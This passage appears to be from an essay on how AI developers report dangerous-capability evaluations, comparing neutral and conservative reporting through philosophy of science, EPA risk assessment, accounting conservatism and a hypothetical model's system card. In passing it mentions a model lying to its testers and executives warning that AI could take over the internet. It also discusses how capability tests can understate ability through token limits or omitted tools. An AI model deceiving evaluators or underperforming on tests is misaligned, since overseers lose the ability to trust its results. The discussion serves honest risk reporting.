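The argument from the consequences of error takes the probability as given and concerns what to do about it. Some philosophers of science go further and argue that these consequences matter even when a scientist decides what to accept as true. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) starts from the premise that a scientist's job includes accepting and rejecting hypotheses. He argues that because evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, the scientist must decide whether the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be.

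Rudner argued that we would want to be very sure a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but would settle for less confidence that a batch of belt buckles is sound. He also wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had required before accepting that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had thought about the problem in those terms at all.

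Philosophers use Carl Hempel's term "inductive risk" for the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Wrongly accepting that "Larch can't help a novice make a biological weapon" is much more like wrongly accepting that a drug is safe than wrongly accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound. On Rudner's argument, the developer should want much stronger evidence before writing that sentence than before writing that Larch is bad at chess.

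Rudner was mainly concerned with the final verdict. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argued that scientists take the same kind of risk earlier, when they choose a method, classify the data and interpret the results, often without policymakers learning of it. Her main example is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical dosed rats with dioxins, a group of pollutants, for two years and then looked for tumours. Pathologists have examined the same slides of female rats' livers at least three times: for the original study, in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and in 1990 for the paper industry. The tumour counts differed each time. The seven experts in the 1990 review could not agree on how to classify the growths, so they decided by majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin regulation after their review.

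A pathologist will miss some cancers by counting every doubtful growth as harmless, but will raise false alarms by counting them all as malignant. People who grade dangerous capability tests have the same problem with unclear results. Suppose Larch writes 40 plans for a laboratory procedure, and experts find 22 workable, 10 unworkable and eight unclear. Larch's success rate is 55% if the unclear plans count as failures and 75% if they count as successes. Douglas thinks whoever decides how to count them should consider who would suffer from a wrong choice.

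The dioxin study also shows that a negative result may prove little. The toxicologists had 50 female rats at each dose, too few to detect one extra cancer in every hundred animals. Rats on the lowest dose had no significant excess of tumours, but either the dose was harmless or the group could have been too small to reveal the harm. Larch's developer would have similar trouble testing a step that every weapon-maker must complete. If Larch succeeds at the step on 1% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, there is about a 60% chance that it will fail all 50 attempts in a test. Someone who can recognise a right answer and tries 300 times has a 95% chance of getting one.

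This is a strong argument against writing that Larch lacks the ability, but a much weaker one for writing that Larch has it. Both are hypotheses, and a developer that declines to accept either one can write that the tests do not settle the question. It has to report a doubt about safety as a finding of danger only if it limits itself to two labels.

Douglas herself says values can affect how much evidence a scientist demands but can't serve as evidence. Under this rule, a developer could run ten times as many trials because an epidemic would be terrible, but it couldn't raise its estimate from 5% to 50% for that reason.

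Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists can report the probability of a hypothesis and leave others to accept or reject it. Rudner had already answered a version of this objection. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 20% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 20%, and must have judged the evidence for that to be good enough. He seems to be right, but it doesn't follow that the scientist should report 40%. A developer worried that the 20% is wrong can test more or publish a range.

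Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts that critics have found real faults in Rudner's argument and tries to repair it. She argues, partly from the form in which advisers have to communicate their results, that for practical reasons they can't avoid value judgements. A developer whose safety policy has a single threshold is in this position. Its estimate may be a spread of probabilities, but the policy requires a yes or no on whether the model is over the threshold, so the developer has to convert the spread into one answer. This repair brings the argument back to the premise about labels, and it is strongest where the developer doesn't control the format.

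Philosophers still disagree about whether this argument applies to risk assessment. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, defend it against Brian MacGillivray, who wants to keep values out. They grant that his criticisms work against some versions of the argument, but maintain that research involves trade-offs no formal method can resolve. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) extends the argument to definitions of artificial general intelligence, arguing that the choice of definition could have large social effects. A developer makes a similar choice when it decides what counts as "significantly" helping a novice.

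### Correcting the test

So far, this section has treated a conservative report as a departure from the developer's best estimate. But if published results already understate danger, reporting the more dangerous reading would bring them closer to the truth.

Some of the understatement comes from tests that limit how many tokens a model can use. In a UK AI Security Institute study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave up to 12 models much higher limits than usual on seven sets of hard tasks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, they allowed five million tokens, compared with a typical published limit of 64,000. They also let the models submit answers repeatedly and replace old work with summaries when they ran short of room. Scores on several of the sets, including those in cybersecurity and mathematics,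 kept rising well past the usual limits. Newer models usually reached higher scores when the limits were high, so a test with a low fixed limit may understate ability more with each generation.

A neutral reporter has to correct for this as well. Suppose skilled outsiders have usually got scores about 0.08 higher from the developer's earlier models than its own testers did before release. The testers measured 0.74 for Larch, so the best estimate of what such outsiders will get from it is 0.82, which is above the developer's threshold of 0.80. Publishing that estimate beside the measurement is no more biased than adding two kilos to the reading of a scale that reads two kilos light. But if the past gaps ranged from 0.02 to 0.15, and the developer added 0.15 to be on the safe side, the extra 0.07 would be a lean toward the more dangerous reading and would need a separate justification.

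A correction can also overshoot. In one of McFadyen and colleagues' two conditions, the models learned whether each answer was right and could try again if it was wrong. A hacker gets much the same help, since it is usually obvious whether a break-in has worked. Someone trying to make a pathogen may need weeks in a laboratory to find out that one step failed, so a score that relies on instant feedback could exaggerate how much the model would help them.

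### Offsetting the developer

A developer's reluctance to report danger is harder to correct than a scale's error, because the developer can react to the correction. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) raises the possibility that thresholds will encourage artificially low estimates of risk. Suppose one developer privately puts the chance of danger at 10% and publishes 5%. A rule that doubled every published figure would recover its private estimate, but it would also turn an honest rival's 10% into 20%. And once the first developer knew about the rule, it could publish 2.5%, which would be doubled to only 5%.

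Requiring more proof of good news may work better than adding a fixed amount to bad news. Gao (2013), in *A measurement approach to conservatism and earnings management*, shows why the best accounting rule might treat the two differently. Managers can and will influence the facts in a report in their own favour, so the rule should require more verification of favourable facts. This reasoning applies well to capability tests, because a developer can make a model fail without lying, by cutting the token budget, leaving out the tools or giving up after a day. Making a weak model succeed at a hard task is much more difficult. As long as developers prefer to look safe, the tests their models fail need more checking than the tests they pass. If a developer wanted its model to look powerful, reports of danger would need the stricter checks by Gao's reasoning.

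A stricter standard might also reduce the temptation to manipulate results. Chen, Hemmer and Zhang (2007), in *On the Relation between Conservatism in Accounting Standards and Incentives*, modelled a firm whose potential investors use its accounts to value it and whose current shareholders use them to monitor the manager. The current shareholders have a reason to inflate them to raise the valuation, but doing so makes the accounts less useful for monitoring. In the model, a standard deliberately biased downward led to a more efficient contract with the manager than an unbiased one.

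*Effects of corporate governance and managerial optimism on accounting conservatism and manipulation* (Caskey and Laux, 2013) attributes the mechanism to a smaller difference between the share prices that follow good and bad reports. In an invented example, 50 firms are worth $100 million each and another 50 are worth nothing. If reports are accurate, investors pay $100 million after a good report and nothing after a bad one, so the owner of a worthless firm gains $100 million by faking a good report. If a stricter standard also gives bad reports to 10 of the valuable firms, then 10 of the 60 firms with bad reports are valuable. Investors will pay about $17 million for any of the 60, and the gain from faking falls to about $83 million. A danger label might work the same way if some fairly safe models also carried it, since a developer would lose less by accepting it.

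But in Caskey and Laux's own model, conservatism makes manipulation worse. A manager wants to expand the firm, and the board will agree only after a good report. Some signals behind the reports are uninformative, and a conservative system turns more of these into bad reports. This helps the board block poor projects, but it gives the manager more to gain by tampering. Precautionary classification looks more like this case than like a share sale, because it turns an inconclusive test into a reason to delay a release or pay for stronger safeguards. In the model, boards with better oversight can be more conservative, since their managers find it harder to tamper.

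Bertomeu, Darrough and Xue (2017), in *Optimal conservatism with earnings manipulation*, found another way conservatism can backfire. Conservatism makes good reports rarer, so the firm has to tie pay more steeply to performance to keep the manager working hard, which gives the manager more reason to manipulate earnings. They found that an intermediate level of conservatism is best.

Better incentives don't necessarily make reports more accurate. Ewert and Wagenhofer (2016), in *Increasing Internal Controls Incentives and Welfare Through Conservative Accounting*, found that conservatism could raise or lower the chance that a report matches the firm's true result, but that it gave managers more reason to improve the internal controls that prevent accounting errors. If an AI developer had to meet a strict standard before reporting that a model lacks a dangerous capability, it might likewise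 spend more on its tests.

Disciplining a reporter doesn't always require pessimism. In Chen, Mittendorf and Zhang (2010), *Endogenous Accounting Bias when Decision Making and Control Interact*, an unbiased report is best if the owner uses it only to make a decision. Some bias becomes useful once the owner also has to motivate a manager, but that bias is toward good news when the manager must both raise output and reduce uncertainty. Errors in either direction harm the owner equally in this model, so the result doesn't contradict the 2% calculation.

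Data from real companies offer the offset argument some support. García Lara, García Osma and Penalva (2015), in *Accounting conservatism and the limits to earnings management*, studied a large sample of US firms from 1991 onward. Firms that recognised losses sooner manipulated their accounting adjustments less, but they did more to inflate their profits by changing how they ran the business, for instance by cutting research or offering aggressive discounts. On balance, these firms were less likely to look as though they had manipulated their way to an earnings target, though this may be because careful managers do less of both kinds of manipulation. Similarly, an AI developer under a stricter reporting standard could word its system card scrupulously but run fewer of the tests that might reveal dangerous capabilities.

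## The case for a best estimate with the safety margin shown separately

Supporters of neutral reporting accept that overlooking a dangerous ability may do far more harm than a false warning, but they would leave extra caution to whoever decides about release, safeguards or purchase. They think a developer that makes some of these decisions itself should publish its safety margin separately from its best estimate. Readers can then see both the evidence and the margin, and replace the margin with their own.

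Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether scientists can report uncertain findings this way. American regulators had a similar dispute over cancer risks in the 1980s and 1990s, with more at stake and better records of what each side wanted.

### Vaccine for children or monkeys

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) agreed with Rudner that anyone who accepts hypotheses has to weigh the consequences of a mistake, but denied that accepting them is the scientist's job. He argued that scientists should report probabilities and leave the decisions to others.

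His main example is a batch of polio vaccine. Tests on a sample give some probability that the whole batch is free of live virus, but that hypothesis doesn't specify whether the vaccine is for children, for whom a mistake could be terrible, or for pet monkeys. Suppose the chance of live virus is 1 in 1,000. A doctor will inject children only if the chance is below 1 in a million, while a vet will inject monkeys if it is below 1 in 100. If the scientist declares the batch unsafe, the monkeys miss a vaccine the vet had good reason to use, but if the scientist declares it safe, the doctor may inject the children. Always applying the strictest standard doesn't help, because it gives the wrong answer to everyone with a less strict one. Reporting the chance as 1 in 1,000 lets the doctor and the vet both decide correctly.

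Similarly, a regulator deciding whether to allow Larch's public release and a vaccine laboratory deciding whether to use it in a secure facility need different amounts of assurance about the same ability.

Jeffrey admitted that his view needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence makes a hypothesis probable, and that even with one the practical difficulties would be great. He also admitted that it looks nothing like ordinary science, since physics books list Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching probabilities. He counted Rudner's objection about probabilities among the weightiest, but replied that scientists have no more business accepting a hypothesis about a probability than any other. This reply is less convincing than his vaccine example, because somebody still has to put a number in the report. Hatchwell, in *Individual values and inductive risk*, has since offered a new defence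 of Jeffrey, using theories of how rational people hold beliefs.

### Claiming less to be more certain

*In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz, 2013) tried to support Jeffrey's conclusion without relying on probabilities. Betz thought Rudner's successors had given scientists too few options. A scientist who must declare that dioxins cause cancer, or that they don't, has to risk being wrong when the evidence is thin. But the scientist can instead give a range, call something possible or unlikely, or state what follows from a certain assumption.

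In the earlier example, Douglas would have Larch's developer consider who might suffer before deciding how to count the eight unclear laboratory plans. Betz would have the developer avoid that decision by reporting both success rates, 55% and 75%, with the assumption behind each.

Douglas anticipated this answer and argued that a statement of uncertainty can itself be wrong, so whoever decides that it is accurate enough makes a moral judgement about the consequences of error. If a developer publishes a 20% chance of danger when the evidence supports 40%, people may be harmed. Betz replied that scientists can keep weakening a claim until it is as secure as the facts that policymakers already take for granted, such as that plutonium is toxic. For example, a developer may be very unsure whether Larch can help a novice make a weapon, but practically certain that the tests have not ruled it out.

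This works, but it gives less information. "The tests have not ruled it out" is true of Larch and probably of most capable models, so it won't help a regulator choose between them. The developer still has to decide how much to say, and a more useful statement is more likely to be wrong. Douglas seems right that the consequences of error may properly affect that decision, but they affect how much the developer commits itself to and don't require it to err toward danger. A range such as "between 5% and 40%" is careful without being conservative. Neutral reporting therefore requires only that reporters don't tilt their results on purpose, not that science be free of values.

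### Worst cases at the Environmental Protection Agency

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) deliberately tilted its estimates of cancer risk from chemicals toward caution. For each chemical, it had to work out how much factories released, how much people took in, and how much cancer each dose caused. It filled gaps in all three steps with cautious assumptions. Under its 1986 guidelines, the agency aimed for a "plausible upper bound" on the risk rather than a best estimate.

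That year Nichols and Zeckhauser described these assumptions in *The Perils of Prudence*. The agency often assumed that factories ran at full capacity. Its "maximum individual risk" was the risk to someone who spent their whole life at the most polluted spot, never leaving even to go to school. It took its animal data from the most sensitive strain tested and counted benign tumours along with malignant ones. It also usually assumed that risk falls only in proportion to dose, which can give estimates hundreds or thousands of times higher than other models at the low doses most people receive.

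Nichols and Zeckhauser mainly objected that exaggerating some risks more than others distorts priorities. If the agency had exaggerated every risk equally, it could still have compared them. But suppose chemical A is twice as dangerous as chemical B, and cautious assumptions double the estimate for A and multiply the estimate for B by ten. B now looks two and a half times as dangerous as A. A regulator who bans B and leaves A on the market makes people less safe than one who bans A and leaves B.

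The distortion tends to be greatest where the least is known. In another of their examples, one chemical poses a known cancer risk of 1 in 10,000 a year. A second has a 95% chance of being harmless and a 5% chance of posing a risk of 1 in 1,000. An upper-bound estimate makes the second look ten times worse than the first. But the chance of getting cancer from it is 5% of 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 20,000, which is half the risk from the first.

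Testing a chemical more thoroughly could also make it look worse, because each extra species gave the agency another chance to find a sensitive one. A developer that publishes only its most alarming result would have the same problem. Suppose two models from different developers are equally capable, and every test score has a random error of about 0.04. On average, the higher of two scores will be 0.02 too high and the highest of ten will be 0.06 too high, so the developer that tested more would appear to have the more dangerous model.

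Their most detailed real example was lead in petrol. The EPA estimated that cutting lead would bring 150,000 children's blood lead below potentially hazardous levels and might prevent 5,000 deaths a year among middle-aged men. Critics objected that the change would put more benzene, which causes cancer, into the air. The two risks were hard to compare because the agency had estimated them differently. For benzene, it extrapolated from studies of workers exposed to several hundred parts per million down to a few parts per billion, then applied the result to the whole population. For lead, it counted only effects documented near current exposures, and its heart disease figures covered only white men aged 40 to 59.

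The agency tightened the lead limit anyway. Even the inflated estimate for benzene from service stations came to fewer than four cancers a year, and further analysis suggested that reducing lead would also reduce benzene overall. So the case shows that conservative estimates can make a comparison misleading, but not that they led to a bad decision. For evidence of bad decisions, Nichols and Zeckhauser relied on a review of regulations by John Morrall, which found that the government typically spent much more per life saved on cancer rules than on safety rules. Those figures fit their argument, although people may also have been willing to pay more to avoid cancer.

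Nichols and Zeckhauser did not think people should be indifferent to risk. A homeowner may pay $200 to insure a $100,000 house against a 1 in 1,000 chance of fire, though the expected loss is only $100. The homeowner can think the extra $100 is worth paying as a precaution without believing that the chance of fire is 2 in 1,000.

Their argument applies less neatly to weapons than to chemicals. They could largely set aside catastrophes because environmental carcinogens cause scattered cases of cancer, while an engineered epidemic could kill enormous numbers of people at once. They doubted that a thousand deaths in one event are worse than a thousand separate deaths, and someone worried about the collapse of a society will disagree. But they also pointed out that giving extra weight to catastrophes is no reason to report them as more likely than they are.

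### Finkel against McClellan and North

In 1994 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, published a report on how the EPA assessed toxic air pollutants. The committee that wrote it could not agree on a principle for choosing assumptions when data were missing, so it recommended none and printed two appendices arguing opposing positions.

Adam Finkel wrote the National Academies' appendix in favour of caution, *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*. He proposed that when scientists have several plausible models, the agency should use the one that gives the highest risk estimate. It should switch only when knowledgeable scientists generally agree that another model now represents the cautious end of the plausible range. Within the chosen model, it should publish the uncertainty and let officials choose openly how cautious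 to be. It should also tell readers that its estimates are deliberately cautious.

Roger McClellan and Warner North replied in the National Academies' *Making Full Use of Scientific Information in Risk Assessment*. They didn't mind the agency starting from cautious assumptions, but they objected to making caution the test that new evidence had to pass, which they thought would discourage research. The first estimate for formaldehyde put the upper bound on cancer risk at 1.6% for exposure to one part per million. Measurements of how much of the chemical reached the tissues of rats lowered this to 0.28%, and later measurements in monkeys lowered it to 0.033%, about a fiftieth of the original. Finkel answered that scientists already put more money and effort into showing that risks are lower than feared than into showing that they are higher. An estimate that starts too high is therefore more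 likely to attract the research that corrects it than one that starts too low.

The two sides also disagreed about how a traveller should plan a taxi ride to the airport. Finkel's traveller doesn't know whether the airline will have a dozen ticket agents or only one and a 20-minute queue. She allows more than the ten-minute midpoint, because missing the plane is much worse than waiting for it. McClellan and North thought she would rather know the possible travel times and their chances: normally 30 minutes by road, a 20% chance of a delay of ten to 30 minutes, and less than a 5% chance that the drive takes over an hour. Their answer is better because it also suits a traveller who can easily catch the next flight, and Finkel's traveller can still leave early.

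Finkel was more persuasive about who is able to add a margin. He argued that if assessors publish only a central figure, the official who adds a safety factor can't know how much uncertainty it has to cover. Suppose two hazards each have a best estimate of 10, but the plausible worst case is 15 for one and 100 for the other. Doubling both estimates gives 20, which is more than the first hazard needs and far too little for the second. This is a good reason not to publish a best estimate alone, but it doesn't justify presenting 15 and 100 as the estimates.

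He also showed that "best estimate" is ambiguous. Risks can't fall below zero but may be very large, so a small chance of a huge risk pulls the mean far above the median. If the uncertainty is a factor of ten in either direction, the mean is about 14 times the median. A developer that reports the median, or the most likely outcome, will understate the expected harm while believing its estimate is neutral. Nichols and Zeckhauser agreed that the mean is the right figure. In their example, a chemical has a 90% chance of posing a risk of 1 in 100,000 and a 10% chance of posing a risk of 1 in 10,000. The mean is 1.9 in 100,000, nearly double the most likely value and about a fifth of the upper bound.

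Even the mean can obscure too much when experts hold incompatible theories. Suppose reviewers think there is an 80% chance that a lack of hands-on skill would stop novices from making a weapon, whatever information they got from Larch, and a 20% chance that they lack only information. A single expected risk describes neither possibility. Finkel, McClellan and North all opposed reporting only such an average. McClellan and North would give readers both theories and the probability of each. Finkel would base the estimate on the more dangerous theory until scientists agreed to drop it, because he didn't trust anyone to assign precise odds to rival theories.

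This left the two sides closer than their papers' titles suggest. Both wanted officials to see the uncertainty within a model and the agency to disclose its cautious assumptions. They disagreed mainly about rival theories, which are also what AI developers know least about.

### How hidden margins multiply

Neither side defended margins that readers can't see, and these can become enormous without anyone intending it. Imagine that Larch's developer estimates the yearly harm from misuse by multiplying five quantities: the number of people who try to make a weapon, the share of the necessary tasks that Larch can help with, a factor for how much more help a skilled user could get than the testers did, the chance that the attackers manage everything else, and the number of victims if they succeed. A different team supplies each figure and, to be careful, gives a value with only a 5% chance of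 being too low.

Suppose each quantity is lognormal, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve. This distribution often suits positive quantities that could be several times higher or lower than expected, but it only roughly fits shares and probabilities, which can't exceed 1. If the logarithm has a standard deviation of σ, its 95th percentile is 1.645σ above its median.

Multiplying quantities means adding their logarithms. The five cautious figures therefore put the developer's estimate 5 × 1.645σ above the middle. But the true spread of the total is much less than 5σ, because independent errors partly cancel. Their variances add, which gives a variance of 5σ² and a standard deviation of √5σ. Dividing one by the other shows how extreme the estimate is:

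z = (5 × 1.645σ) / (√5σ) = 1.645 × √5 ≈ 3.68

A value 3.68 standard deviations above the middle of a bell curve is at about the 99.99th percentile. Each team accepted a 1 in 20 chance that its figure was too low, but the chance that the final estimate is too low is only about 1 in 8,500. To get a 95th percentile for the total, each team should have used roughly its 77th percentile. *A Note on Compounded Conservatism* (Bogen, 1994) sets out the general rule that multiplying upper percentiles of independent factors gives a still higher percentile of their product.

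The spread σ cancels out of the formula for the percentile, but it does affect the size of the exaggeration. If each 95th percentile is three times the median, the developer's estimate is 243 times the median harm, while the true 95th percentile is only about 12 times the median. If each is one and a half times the median, the estimate is 7.6 times the median harm and the true 95th percentile is about 2.5 times. Cullen (1994), in *Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, compared both kinds of measure, using five analyses from the literature for the more complex cases. She found that compounding had a dramatic effect in some cases and a less notable one in others.

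The factors may also be correlated, since a group skilled enough to get more out of Larch would probably be better at the laboratory work too. If the logarithms of each pair of factors had a correlation of 0.5, the estimate would be at about the 98th percentile.

When uncertainty is very wide, multiplying cautious figures can understate the expected harm, a result Finkel used against critics of the EPA. If one standard deviation is a factor of 30 in either direction, the 95th percentile of a lognormal quantity is about 269 times the median, but the mean is about 325 times the median. Five such 95th-percentile figures multiply to less than the expected harm, even though their product is at the 99.99th percentile. A chain of cautious assumptions may therefore exaggerate the expected harm many times over or understate it, and readers can't tell which unless they see the spread of each factor.

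### How insurers show the margin

Insurers also have to estimate harm that hasn't happened yet, and their accounting standard requires them to separate the estimate from the margin. Under the IFRS Foundation's *IFRS 17 Insurance Contracts* (2017), an insurer first makes an unbiased estimate of its future payments, calculated as the probability-weighted mean of the full range of outcomes. This estimate must reflect current conditions. The insurer then adds a risk adjustment, which is the compensation it requires for bearing the uncertainty. It must estimate the adjustment separately and disclose the confidence level it corresponds to.

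Suppose an insurer expects to pay $100 million in claims, with a standard deviation of $12 million. To be 75% confident of covering them, it adds about $8 million and reports a liability of $108 million. A rival with the same standard deviation expects to pay $90 million and adds $18 million. It also reports $108 million, but at a confidence level of about 93%. Someone who saw only the totals would think the two insurers had equally costly customers, when the second has less costly customers and more cautious management.

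The standard also requires insurers to show how their results would change under other reasonably possible conditions, and to compare up to ten years of past estimates with the claims that followed. An insurer that always sets its "unbiased" estimate too high will eventually have a record of claims below its estimates.

The standard doesn't specify how cautious insurers should be. *IFRS 17 Risk Adjustment* (2021), a set of educational slides, explains that insurers may choose their method, but that rare and severe risks should bring larger adjustments than frequent and mild ones. The FRAB's *IFRS 17 Update* (2021), a paper for the British government's financial reporting advisers, predicted that many private insurers would use a confidence level of 75%. The FRC's *IFRS 17 Insurance Contracts Interim Disclosures*, a review by Britain's accounting regulator, found that the quality of disclosures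 varied, particularly where the standard leaves companies a choice, as it does with the risk adjustment.

An insurer's adjustment reflects its own attitude to risk, which makes sense because the insurer pays the claims. But an AI developer would bear only a small part of the harm from an epidemic, so the margin it chose for itself might be far too small. A published policy or a regulator should therefore set the confidence level, though developers can still use the insurers' format.

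### A specimen entry for Larch

The table shows how a system card entry might look in this format. It uses Larch's measured score and the gap between testers and skilled outsiders from the earlier sections. The figures for the previous model and the reviewers are newly invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Ability tested | Troubleshooting for known biological weapons |
| Measured score, safeguards off | 0.74 (89 of 120 problems) |
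| Correction for skilled outsiders | +0.08, the average gap for earlier models |
| Best estimate | 0.82 |
| Safety margin | +0.09, for 95% confidence |
| Figure used for decisions | 0.91 |
| Score considered dangerous | 0.90 |
| If the gap is 0.02 or 0.15 instead | Best estimate of 0.76 or 0.89 |
| Previous model | Best estimate 0.71; outsiders later reached 0.73 |
| Chance that Larch is over the policy's threshold | 20%; reviewers ranged from 5% to 40% |
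| Action | Stronger safeguards |

The summary at the front of the card could then read: "Larch probably falls short of the threshold, but there is a one in five chance that it does not. It gets the stronger safeguards because its score with the safety margin is over our line."

The margin comes from two sources of error. The random choice of problems gives the score a standard error of about 0.04, and the gap for earlier models has varied by about as much. The combined standard error is 0.057, and the margin is 1.645 times that, or 0.09. On these figures alone, there is about an 8% chance that a skilled outsider would score above 0.90. The reviewers' 20% is higher because they also doubt that 0.90 is the right threshold, or that virology problems are a good guide to weapon-making.

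Readers can change the margin to suit their needs. The vaccine laboratory that runs Larch behind locked doors might accept 75% confidence. It would then add only 0.04, get 0.86, and treat Larch as under the line. A regulator could insist on 99%. If Larch's successor has a best estimate of 0.92, both models will get the stronger safeguards, but the card will show that the successor is probably over the line even without a margin.

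Showing the margin separately also makes it harder to count the same caution twice. The developer's original warning line of 0.80 already included a margin of 0.10, so comparing it with 0.91, which includes the new margin, would apply both. A reviewer who could see both margins would probably notice the double counting.

### When nobody can supply the numbers

One objection is that this entry looks far more scientific than the evidence behind it justifies. A home insurer can learn from thousands of past fires, while Larch's developer has 120 problems, a handful of earlier models and some reviewers who disagree. Nobody has a record of novices who tried to make weapons with and without Larch. A "95%" that covers only the errors that are easy to measure may give readers more confidence than a vague warning would, with less justification.

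Nichols and Zeckhauser faced the same difficulty in estimating cancer risk. They admitted that at several critical steps nobody could judge objectively how likely the rival estimates were, and that the only option was to ask a number of experts for subjective probabilities. These probabilities are still useful if readers can see where they came from. A regulator can see how little the experts agree from "Reviewers ranged from 5% to 40%", but not from "20%" alone.

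Where experts can't give honest probabilities, the developer can make a less precise claim. Betz pointed to the UN climate panel's guidance for its authors, which distinguishes six states of knowledge and the kind of statement that fits each. When scientists know enough, they can give a full probability distribution. When they know less, they may be able to give only a probability, a range, an order of magnitude or the direction of an effect, and when they know least, they can say only that they understand the matter poorly. Larch's developer could give a distribution for the test score and a range for the gap between its testers and skilled outsiders. It might know only the direction of Larch's effect on a novice's chances, and almost nothing about how many people would try.

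Nichols and Zeckhauser would warn against reporting only a range. Assessors can choose among almost limitless assumptions, and an official who receives a range from "harmless" to "catastrophic" has to make a scientific judgement that the scientists avoided. A developer should therefore say which end it thinks is more likely whenever it has grounds to.

Conservative reporting under Finkel's rule doesn't require assessors to put odds on rival theories, but they must still decide which theories are plausible so they can use the most cautious one. McClellan and North doubted that scientists could agree on what is plausible, or show that a theory isn't, outside the range of observed data. Dangerous capability tests are nearly always outside that range, because it would be unethical to let the real harm happen in order to observe it. Under Finkel's rule, a developer might therefore have to report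 almost every strong model as dangerous, with a safety margin of unknown size.

The developer can separate the evidence from the caution even without numbers. It might write, "Our reviewers disagreed about whether Larch would help a novice, and our tests do not settle the question. We are applying the stronger safeguards because a mistake could be very harmful." If better tests later settle the question, the developer can rewrite the first sentence and then decide whether the safeguards are still worth having.

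## The case that warnings of danger also advertise the product

A company that writes down its inventory looks poorer. A developer that reports that Larch can break into computer networks alarms some readers, but it also tells software firms that Larch is an exceptional programmer. Critics of the AI companies therefore think the accounting comparison is backwards. By Gao's reasoning, a danger claim needs the stricter checks if it flatters the product.

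### Claiming little and assuming the worst

Suppose Larch's developer has the model search widely used software for security flaws, and it reports 500. Experts have time to check a random 50, and they confirm 30. A scientist who wants to avoid overstating Larch's ability will write that it has found 30 confirmed flaws. A security officer who wants to avoid underestimating the danger will prepare for 480, since all 450 unchecked reports could be real. Both are being conservative, but in different senses, and the best estimate, about 300, is conservative in neither.

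Accountants rarely need to separate the two meanings of "conservative", claiming little and assuming the worst, because both produce a low profit figure. The meanings conflict for a dangerous capability. Greater ability brings greater danger, so claiming little produces a low estimate and assuming the worst produces a high one. If a developer calls its estimate "conservative" without explaining the word, readers can't tell whether the true value is probably higher or lower. For example, Anthropic has said that its models speed up its research, though not yet by a factor of 2. That is a modest claim about the models' ability, which also makes it reassuring about the danger.

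Some warnings of danger advertise a product better than others. In cybersecurity, defenders pay for the same skill that attackers would misuse, so a warning about that skill also advertises the model to defenders. Drug companies want a model that is good at biology, but few want one that helps with weapons. A report that a model lied to its testers would attract very few customers. The objection is therefore strongest for hacking ability, which was also the subject of the best documented dispute.

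### Serazio's argument and Alexander's reply

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning publicly that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade and adding that this was not a marketing stunt. Serazio (2026), who teaches communication at Boston College, replied in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that the risk could be real and the warning still good for business, "intentional or not". He joked that an AI that can wipe out civilization can surely handle work emails. He argued that companies with such high valuations must seem to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end history.

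Serazio doesn't accuse anyone of lying, so evidence that the warnings are sincere can't refute him. But a true warning can advertise a product as well as a false one, so a warning being good for business is a reason to check it but doesn't prove it wrong. Showing that warnings do help business would also take sales or investment data. Serazio studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and found themes including empowerment and efficiency, which suggests that companies sell convenience in their paid advertising.

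Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, compared the warnings with the companies' behaviour. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had just written that AI models might be able to take over the entire internet within six to 12 months. Legum thought Amodei's proposed remedies were "relatively toothless" and saw no substantive sign that Anthropic was slowing down. The complaint about the remedies is fair, but both points are weak evidence of insincerity, because a company might believe its own warning and keep building if it expects its rivals to do so regardless.

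Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, rejected the claims that AI companies warn of danger to hype their products, to distract people from present harms, or to win regulations that shut out smaller rivals. He thought such plots would be a very stupid way to run a business, and he pointed out that many people outside the companies are also worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at large AI conferences, most of them academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. Several people gave up money or jobs to raise the alarm, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who risked $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to promise not to criticise the company. Alexander's other main evidence is that the executives held these views before they had anything to sell. Amodei was debating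 the danger of superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

This is a convincing argument against a plot, but it does not rebut Serazio's version. It also concerns beliefs about where AI is heading, while a system card reports what one model did on particular tests. Executives who have feared powerful AI since 2013 may sincerely read an ambiguous score as alarming, perhaps even if the warning lost them money.

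Warnings may cost a developer money if governments act on them. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had shut down access to Anthropic's Mythos 5, then let the company start restoring it to a limited group of approved organisations. The administration had also asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only as a limited preview, because of national security concerns. The developers' own warnings may not have prompted these actions, since governments have other sources of information, but a company that wanted only publicity would have to consider the risk of such restrictions.

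Critics of safety warnings can have commercial motives too. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) argued that industry insiders and political groups who want AI left unregulated were promoting the story that the warnings are a "psyop". He conceded that well-funded groups also promote the warnings and deserve scepticism. Comparing motives won't settle whether a given report exaggerates, so it is more useful to check the report itself.

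### The launch of Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) claimed that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic did not offer the model to the general public. It gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could repair important software before attackers had anything similar.

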